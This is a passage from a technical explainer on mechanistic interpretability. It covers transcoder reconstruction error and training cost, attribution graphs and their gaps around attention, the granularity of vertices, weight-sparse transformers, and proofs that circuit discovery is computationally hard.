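| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 vertices to 55 makes it much easier to read but raises the share of unexplained input from 13% to 30%. Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. Many pruned graphs are larger than this one, with hundreds of vertices and tens of thousands of edges.

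### How much the features capture

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The reconstruction error is the share of the variation in MLP outputs that a transcoder does not reproduce.

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
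| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The last row comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who used different text, so the comparison with the other rows is approximate. Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as the 18-layer model's but nearly twice the error, which suggests that more capable models need much larger feature dictionaries.

In Qwen3-8B, the error is concentrated in the middle layers. When every layer had ten active features, the transcoder missed more than 40% of the variation in layers 15 to 19 but less than 4% in the last layer. Letting training decide how to distribute the active features across layers reduced the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Across transcoders with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, each doubling of that number reduced the error by about 11%. If that trend continued,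 halving the error would take about 76 times as many features.

On 100 prompts, the graphs for Qwen3-8B had an average completeness score of 0.902 but a replacement score of only 0.617, so about 38% of the influence on the output started in error vertices. Most vertices had nearly complete inputs, but the small gaps at each step add up along a path.

A transcoder can have a higher replacement score than another even if its reconstruction is worse. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a transcoder with JumpReLU, and its error of 32.2% was the worst in their comparison. But its replacement score was 0.589, while a transcoder with an error of 27.6% scored 0.577. The JumpReLU transcoder had 452 active features per token and the other had 360, so influence had more routes that avoided the error vertices. The extra features also give a reader more vertices to interpret.

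### What the graphs cost

Training the transcoder takes most of the compute. A cross-layer transcoder needs one encoder matrix per layer, but a decoder matrix for every pair of layers it connects, including each layer with itself. A model with L layers therefore needs L(L + 1)/2 decoders.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, assuming that Nvidia's H100 processors run at half their maximum speed:

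| Model size | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

The larger run takes 18 times as long for a model about four and a half times the size. Most of the increase comes from using more features, more training text and extra decoders.

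Real runs can be less efficient. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for this work, describes training a transcoder for the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer and 300 million tokens. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. The transcoder has 16 encoders and 136 decoders, each containing 65,536 × 2,048 numbers, for a total of about 20 billion weights, many times more than the model it explains. A common rule for estimating training compute, six operations per weight per token, gives 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed that Ameisen and colleagues assume, this would take only about 20 hours on one H100.

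Training also takes a lot of storage, because it needs the model's activations at every layer. For this run, compression reduced these from about 20 terabytes to around 4.

Few features are active on any token, so a program can save time by reading only the active features' decoder vectors. Doing this and dividing the work better cut the time per training step in the Qwen3-8B project from 1.03 seconds to 0.36 on 128 processors. At the faster rate, training on 3.2 billion tokens in batches of 8,192 would take about 39 hours, or roughly 4,900 processor-hours.

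Costs like these limit which models outside researchers can study. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2 because a cross-layer transcoder for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-7B would have cost too much. Separate transcoders for each layer need only L decoders in total, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used them to build graphs for Gemma-3-4b, which accepts images as well as text.

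Once the transcoder exists, one backward pass finds all the incoming edges of a target vertex, so the computation for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and calculate incoming edges only for the vertices with the most influence so far. Each graph still takes so much computation that they evaluated the method on only 260 prompts.

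### Why attention moved the information

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier token connect directly to features that promote saying "Sally". This is correct but doesn't explain how the model selected the right name. Some attention heads probably attended to a word that had previously followed "Aunt". The graph doesn't explain this choice because it happened in the attention pattern, which the method holds fixed.

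Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku chooses between 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", back to the letter B in the question. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which this limitation makes the graph essentially useless.

### Suppressed features and error vertices

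Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, whose outgoing edges are all zero. But the model's behaviour can depend on a feature being off. In Haiku, features for familiar people and topics suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to find out what switched off the "can't answer" features, which the graph omits.

Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they already suspect which ones matter, but it is hard to choose among tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt in each pair. This works when there is an obvious contrasting prompt, but it requires a hypothesis, and one advantage of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without one.

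Error vertices also hide computation. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example, a user used scrambled letters and capitals to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the vertices on the scrambled words were error vertices, so Ameisen and colleagues could see the features involved in the refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them. Large errors are expected here because scrambled text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data.

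### Adding attention to the graph

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried several ways to fill the gap. One was the multitoken transcoder, described in an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its features can move information between tokens, and each feature uses its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead split the attention scores themselves into contributions from features. A head's score for a pair of tokens is x_qᵀ W x_k, where x_q is the vector of the token that is looking for information, x_k is the vector of the token it might attend to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Both vectors are approximately sums of features, so multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of features:

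aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the part in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 such terms for every head, so the researchers list the largest.

They also need to know which heads carried an edge, which is hard to work out when the two features are many layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any head or stay in the residual stream, giving 13 choices at each layer. Ten layers give about 138 billion paths, before counting the tokens a path might visit. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by learning features of the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in the same layer but never through a chain of heads. However, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be accurate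 only very close to the original activations.

This method makes the "Aunt Sally" graph much more informative. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to a title before a name and copy over the information that this is an aunt. At the last "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features that direct these heads' attention, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

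Another pair of prompts shows why it matters which heads carry an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that mark the statement as right or wrong get much of their input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", and these inputs don't explain the difference in answers. But one set of heads attends to "banana" and carries these inputs when the colour fits, and another set does so when it clashes. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that influence where these heads attend changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

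The account of attention is still incomplete. A token receives attention only if its score is high relative to other tokens' scores, and the method has no automatic way to find what kept the others low. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attend to features marking the correct answer, but error vertices prevented them from tracing how the model had computed those features.

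OpenMOSS, an interpretability team at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention substitute, Lorsa, which splits the work of the original heads into many small units, each meant to be understandable on its own. According to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026 to form what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units have their own vertices in these graphs, which also list the pairs of features that made each unit attend from one token to another.

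Another option is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues retrained GPT-2 with a gate on every connection between tokens and a penalty on the number of open gates, while limiting the loss to keep predictions nearly as good as before. Only 0.22% of the attention connections remained active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In ten attribution graphs, the original model needed 3.4 times as many heads as the retrained one to account for 90% of an edge. Calculating the heads' contributions to a graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. However, the simpler graph explains only the retrained model, not the original GPT-2.

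## How the same network looks at different granularities

Two graphs of the same model on the same prompt can differ in length, size and how much of the computation they explain because their vertices differ. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on their 18-layer model using three kinds of vertex: the features of a cross-layer transcoder, the features of per-layer transcoders, and the model's own neurons.

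### Cross-layer and per-layer features

One of their measures is the average path length, the average number of edges on a path between the prompt and the output, weighted by path strength. In the earlier three-vertex graph, the one-edge path has a strength of 0.4 and the two-edge path 0.6, so the average is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.6. The next table compares cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10 million features each.

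| Vertices | Average path length | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer features | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer features | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The path lengths come from an analogy about capital cities and the two scores from a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", so each number describes a single graph. Across a larger set of prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method.

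The completeness scores are almost equal because they cover only direct inputs. The replacement score covers whole paths back to the prompt, so small losses compound. If every step keeps 78% of the influence, a path of 3.7 steps keeps 0.78^3.7, or about 40%. If every step keeps 80%, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about 60%. These estimates are close to the measured replacement scores of 0.37 and 0.61, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. In this example, cross-layer features therefore seem to get most of their advantage from shorter paths rather than from better explanations of individual steps.

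### When a shorter path hides a step

The 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder collapses all these features into features in the first layer.

Such chains can arise because the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so after normalisation, information from early layers fades unless later layers add more of it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time a later layer does this, whereas a single cross-layer feature can write to all the later layers. The shorter graph is easier to read. It is also less fragile, because if one layer's transcoder had failed to learn its Copenhagen feature, a reader of the longer graph couldn't have traced the path further back.

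In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph has the right start and end but omits steps in between.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a network whose steps are known. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons, two for each pair. One of them is ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 only if a = 1 and b = −1. The second layer's single neuron adds up these four activations, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if the values differ in both pairs.

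A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. It learned four first-layer features, one for each combination of inputs where the answer is yes, and these wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. No second-layer feature activated. The resulting graph has one step from input to answer, but the real network has two, and cutting the connection between its layers stops it from working.

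The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 4.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs of Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from the first two layers when the features were cross-layer, but it was spread evenly across layers when they were per-layer. Cross-layer transcoders would produce the same pattern if they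 merged only harmless repetition, as in the Copenhagen chain, so these results don't show how often real steps disappear. When a reader penalised each layer's decoder vectors separately while training on a Qwen 3 model, the distribution of active features changed little, which casts some doubt on the proposed cause.

Per-layer transcoders can also get the mechanism wrong. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread constructs cases where a transcoder matches a model's state after every layer but computes it differently. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the 18-layer model and in its replacements, and found that the two kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of the effects about equally well. The per-layer version was more accurate one layer after the change, but among the largest transcoders, its errors grew slightly faster over later layers.

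### Neurons instead of learned features

To compare features with neurons, Ameisen and colleagues set all neuron activations below a threshold to zero. For their graphs, they chose the threshold at which an automated test rated the neurons about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than these thresholded neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability.

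The threshold matters a lot in this comparison. A graph that keeps every neuron has no reconstruction errors. Arora and colleagues point out that the comparison left out such a graph, so it doesn't show how much transcoders improve on ordinary neurons.

Arora and colleagues kept the model fixed, using Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the vertices. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the vertices by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average activations. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the individual coordinates of the MLPs' outputs. An MLP in this model has more neurons than output coordinates, so the finer division gave the smaller circuit. Arora and colleagues suggest that the non-linear function makes training more likely to align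 useful quantities with neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately, but has no similar effect on the output coordinates.

The ranking method also affected the comparison. With integrated gradients, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features. With relevance patching, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. However, a graph with few vertices can still have many edges. When Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and pruned edges instead, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

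They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of the 257 neurons with high attribution, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". Anthropic's researchers had found the same six categories in Claude 3.5 Haiku using cross-layer features. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. This suggests that the broad account of the computation holds when both the model and the vertices change, although the researchers who sorted the neurons knew which groups they were looking for.

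### Pruning, splitting and grouping

Pruning also makes a graph coarser, because it lumps everything it removes into one unexplained remainder. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the acronym graph in the previous section from 236 vertices to 27, removing the first 99 lowered the completeness score by only 0.04, but removing the last 28 lowered it by 0.12, about ten times as much per vertex. No threshold made the graph small without losing much of the explanation.

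A graph can also be too fine because its features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each "say during" feature was active on only some. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. This is called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so the general feature might respond to American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

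Feature splitting makes it hard to compare graphs across prompts, because the network can use the same mechanism on two prompts whose graphs share no features. A smaller transcoder would have more general features, but it would miss more of the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues instead combine related features into supernodes. To calculate the edge from supernode S to supernode T, they take the share of each T feature's input that comes from S, then average these shares, weighting each feature by the fraction of its input that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two features. The first gets half its input from S and half from elsewhere outside T. The second gets 10% from S, 10% from elsewhere outside T, and 80% from within T. The edge is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2 = 0.43, compared with 0.3 for a simple average. In a chain like the one for Copenhagen, this weighting gives little influence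 to features that mainly repeat what an earlier feature in the supernode contributed.

Grouping per-layer features this way shortens the graph much as a cross-layer transcoder does, but readers can still open the group and inspect its members. The choice of members can be debatable, though. For example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode in one graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

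Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a method of grouping features automatically, which works as follows:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them.
2. The program records where each feature is active on these prompts.
3. Fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles: responding to a particular word, responding to a family of related words, representing a relationship, or promoting a word in the output.
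4. Features with the same role and name become one supernode.

The extra prompts can correct a misleading first impression. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature seems to respond to the word "is". On the extra prompts, the feature is active on various small words just before "capital", so the method labels it "say capital".

For the Dallas prompt, the graph of Gemma-2-2B had 1,182 features. The automatic method grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes, while a person had grouped 21 into five.

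| Grouping | Features | Completeness score | Replacement score | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 40 of 49 |
| By hand | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 of 49 |

Here, any feature outside the supernodes counts as unexplained, so including 22 times as many features raises both scores. The swaps are a better test of whether the groups do what their labels suggest. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state, amplified the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". The two groupings succeeded almost equally often, while swaps using random features never worked. The handmade groups supplied only the amplified features, because nobody had grouped the other 49 graphs by hand. The method was less reliable on some other subjects, and only 18.9% of swaps succeeded when the task was to name a painting's artist.

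### Separate vertices for separate positions

The graph of an image network can have one vertex per channel or one per position in each channel. *Understanding Sparse Neural Networks from their Topology via Multipartite Graph Representations* (Cunegatti, Farina and colleagues, 2023) compares the two.

The difference is especially important once some weights have been set to zero. For example, a layer might have three input channels of 3 by 3 pixels, two output channels and a 2 by 2 filter that moves one pixel at a time. The filter fits in four places, so each output channel has four positions.

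| Graph | Vertices | Edges with all 24 weights | Edges with one weight left per pair of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vertex per channel | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| One vertex per position | 35 | 96 | 24 |

Removing three-quarters of the weights removes three-quarters of the edges in the position graph but none in the channel graph, because every pair of channels is still connected. If the remaining weight is always the top-left one, 15 of the 27 input positions also lose all their connections. The channel graph doesn't show that more than half the image no longer affects the layer's output.

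Cunegatti and colleagues tested whether such details matter using 1,260 networks pruned before training. They used measurements of each graph to predict how much less accurate the pruned network would be than the full one. Among networks pruned to the same degree, the channel graphs explained 10% to 47% of the variation in this loss, and the position graphs 50% to 59%. But the position graphs also joined all the layers together, which allowed six measurements that the separate layers of the channel graphs did not, so the finer vertices may account for only part of the improvement.

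In a language model, a neuron can similarly be represented by one vertex for the whole text or by a separate vertex for each token. Arora and colleagues use a vertex for each token, as attribution graphs do. In "The secretaries near the cars", a neuron that detects plural nouns might be active on both "secretaries" and "cars", but only "secretaries" determines whether the verb is plural. With separate vertices, a circuit can include the neuron at the first noun and exclude it at the second. However, researchers can then combine prompts only if their tokens line up. A single vertex for all tokens suits mechanisms that work anywhere in a text, such as closing a quotation of any length. Circuit sizes are hard to compare across studies because one neuron on a 20-token prompt can count as one vertex or as twenty.

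### Training a network to have a small neuron graph

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code so that each neuron would have only a few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

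The sparse model's graph is very fine-grained. A vertex is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, and it covers all token positions. Every non-zero weight is an edge. A circuit is found by training a mask to remove as many vertices as possible while keeping the loss on a task below a target. On 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

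One circuit, with 12 vertices and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Only 41 edges connect the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network, so a person could plausibly find the mechanism without starting from a particular task.

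Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

These smaller graphs come from less capable models. For a given total number of weights, making more of them zero raises the model's loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed lowers its loss and shrinks its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists scaling and training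 compute as obstacles.

The comparison with dense models changes the network as well as its graph, so a small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that a dense model works the same way. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

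*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues but found evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the sparse models' actual computations.

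## Why finding the best subgraph is computationally hard

The search methods described so far return a small circuit, but none guarantees the smallest. Testing every subset of neurons would find the smallest one, but even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that for many versions of the problem, no algorithm, including those that avoid testing every subset, is fast on every network unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

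### Degrees of hardness

An algorithm counts as fast here if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that have a fast algorithm.

The class NP contains the problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. One example is deciding whether any set of 50 neurons in a network can reproduce its output on a given input, because a single run with only the proposed neurons shows whether they do. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP is different from P, the class of problems that fast algorithms can solve, in which case no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

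For problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed solution can be hard. One such problem is deciding whether some set of 50 neurons reproduces a network's output on every input. If the network has 100 binary inputs, checking a given set means confirming that the outputs match on all 2¹⁰⁰ input combinations.

The complexity class #P covers problems of counting how many solutions exist. The number of solutions can affect how hard it is to find one. For example, if a great many 50-neuron circuits reproduce the output, a search could easily find one.

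A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if it can be solved in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and k is some quantity that may be small in practice, such as the size of the circuit. The function f can grow very fast, but it depends only on k. For example, a brute-force search for the best ten neurons out of a thousand would check about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets, whereas an algorithm that took 2ᵏ × n steps would need only about a million steps. W[1]-hard problems have no FPT algorithm unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal.

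A problem is inapproximable if no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution close to the best one, such as a circuit with at most five more neurons than the smallest.

### From cliques to circuits

Adolfi and colleagues study multi-layer perceptrons with ReLU neurons and an output rounded to 0 or 1. A circuit keeps some of the neurons and all the connections between them, and it is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists for one input is NP-complete.

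The proof translates a known NP-complete problem into a question about circuits. A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every pair, and the known problem is to decide whether a graph contains a clique of k vertices. For any graph, Adolfi and colleagues build a network with four layers, in which every connection has weight 1:

1. An input neuron, which receives a 1.
2. A neuron for each vertex of the graph, active whenever the input neuron is.
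3. A neuron for each edge of the graph, with a bias of −1, so that it is active only if the neurons for both its endpoints are.
4. An output neuron with a bias of 1 − k(k − 1)/2. It is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are, which is the number of edges in a clique of k vertices.

For example, a graph with vertices A, B, C and D and edges AB, AC, BC and CD, with k = 3, gives a network of ten neurons. All four edge neurons are active, so the output neuron receives 4 − 2 = 2, which rounds to 1. Removing the neurons for D and CD leaves a sufficient circuit of eight neurons, because three edge neurons are still active and the output neuron receives 3 − 2 = 1. Any other choice of three edges involves all four vertices and needs nine neurons. The eight-neuron circuit exists only because A, B and C form a clique, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also find cliques quickly.

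The problem is no easier for shallow networks. The network in the proof has four layers however large the graph is, with one input, one output and no weight above 1. Its biases and the size of the circuit depend only on k. Since finding a clique of size k is W[1]-hard, the circuit problem stays hard even if all these quantities are small. Limiting both depth and width makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but only because it limits the size of the whole network, which makes testing every subset feasible.

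For circuits that have to work on all inputs, the problem is Σ2p-complete. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether k conditions from a list are enough to cover every case, given that the whole list does. If the list is "x", "not x" and "x and y", the first two are enough. Each condition becomes a pair of neurons, and a circuit that works on every input has to keep enough pairs to cover every case.

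A fast algorithm can translate the one-input problem into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Good SAT solvers exist, although they can be slow in the worst case. Nobody expects a fast translation into SAT for the all-inputs problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why some circuits match a model on test data but fail on other inputs. It explains why a guarantee for all inputs is hard to get, but it doesn't predict how often a circuit that passes on sampled inputs will fail on others.

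Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. Under standard assumptions, algorithms that are only usually correct or only usually fast don't help either. Weaker guarantees remain possible. The proof that rules out arbitrarily small percentages uses networks with fewer than twice as many neurons as their smallest circuits, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within a factor of two.

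### Ablation, patching and necessary circuits

Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for other questions about circuits. In the table, coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a fast algorithm can check a counterexample.

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: do a few neurons reproduce the output? | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Ablation: does removing a few neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
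| Patching: do a few activations from one run produce its output in other runs? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: do a few neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive every small removal from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting: how many sufficient circuits of a given size are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

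Finding the smallest set of neurons for ablation, patching or a necessary circuit is also inapproximable in all the senses above. For necessary circuits, the proofs also rule out approximation within any constant factor, such as a guarantee of at most ten times the smallest size.

The ablation proof shows that removing neurons one at a time may reveal nothing about which set of neurons would change the output if removed together. It again starts from a graph, but each vertex neuron now has a second neuron that suppresses it, so the network's output is 0. Removing the suppressors of k vertices changes the output to 1 if those vertices form a clique. If k is 10, removing nine or fewer neurons never changes the output.

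Some questions are easier. Checking robustness is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of neurons being checked, so it is feasible for small sets, because a set of 20 has only about a million subsets to test. Finding neurons that are active on every input in one collection and inactive on every input in another takes polynomial time, because it only requires running the network on both collections. This identifies neurons that respond to a concept but does not show what they contribute to the output.

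### Circuits with one known breaking point

A more useful relaxation is the quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal makes it fail. Adolfi and colleagues call this neuron a breaking point. The other neurons may or may not be needed. A fast algorithm can always find such a circuit:

1. Put the neurons in any order, for instance by how important their gradients suggest they are.
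2. Consider the series of networks obtained by removing no neurons, then the first neuron, then the first two, and so on. The first network in the series succeeds and the last one, with no neurons left, fails.
3. Test the network halfway between the known success and the known failure. If it succeeds, it becomes the new known success, and otherwise the new known failure.
4. Repeat step 3 until the success and the failure are neighbours in the series. The success is the circuit, and the neuron that separates it from the failure is the breaking point.

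Suppose the order for the ten-neuron network begins D, AB, AC, BC, CD. Removing all five fails, and so does removing D and AB, but removing only D succeeds. The algorithm stops after these three tests and returns the nine-neuron circuit without D, with AB as its breaking point. This circuit still contains CD, which can never become active without D.

Each test halves the remaining range, so the number of tests grows very slowly with the size of the network. The same procedure would need about 15 tests for the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, compared with 32,000 for ACDC. But a poor ordering can leave nearly the whole network in the circuit.

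In 2019, Ramaswamy used an idea similar to quasi-minimality to study a small set of circuit problems on biological networks, represented as general graphs. Adolfi and colleagues note the resemblance but argue that results for such abstract graphs cannot settle how hard these problems are for artificial neural networks. A problem that is hard for general graphs may be easy for networks with layers and ReLU neurons.

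Adolfi and colleagues also claim that ACDC in effect solves the quasi-minimal problem. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve NP-hard problems, but it is well suited to finding circuits with some breaking points. They think this explains several of its weaknesses, including unneeded components, failures outside the tested inputs, and results that vary with the task and settings.

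The claim is plausible, but the hardness proofs alone don't show that ACDC's circuits must contain unneeded parts. Those proofs concern minimal circuits within a size limit, and ACDC has no such limit. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit of any size.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues give more direct evidence about what one-at-a-time removal achieves. They distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six components:

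- v1 outputs x2.
- v2 and v3 both output x1.
- v4 and v5 both output 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and 0 otherwise.
- v6 always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1. The duplicates cancel out, so the result is always x2.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six components |
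| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v1 |

A search can get stuck at the circuit of v1, v2 and v3. Removing only v2 or only v3 breaks the circuit, because the two cancel each other out, but removing both leaves v1, which is correct on its own.

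For a graph with n components, the halving method finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n tests. A single pass through the components takes n tests and is guaranteed to encounter a quasi-minimal circuit along the way, but not to end with one. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit in at most about n² tests. Hadad and colleagues prove that, in infinitely many cases, none of these procedures reaches a subset-minimal circuit.

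A single pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This property is called monotonicity, and many ordinary tests of faithfulness lack it. In the toy network, v1 is faithful alone but not together with v2.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by using a stricter test than comparing the circuit with the model on sampled inputs. They prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance throughout a continuous region around those inputs. They join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use a neural network verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, to check that the difference stays within the tolerance.

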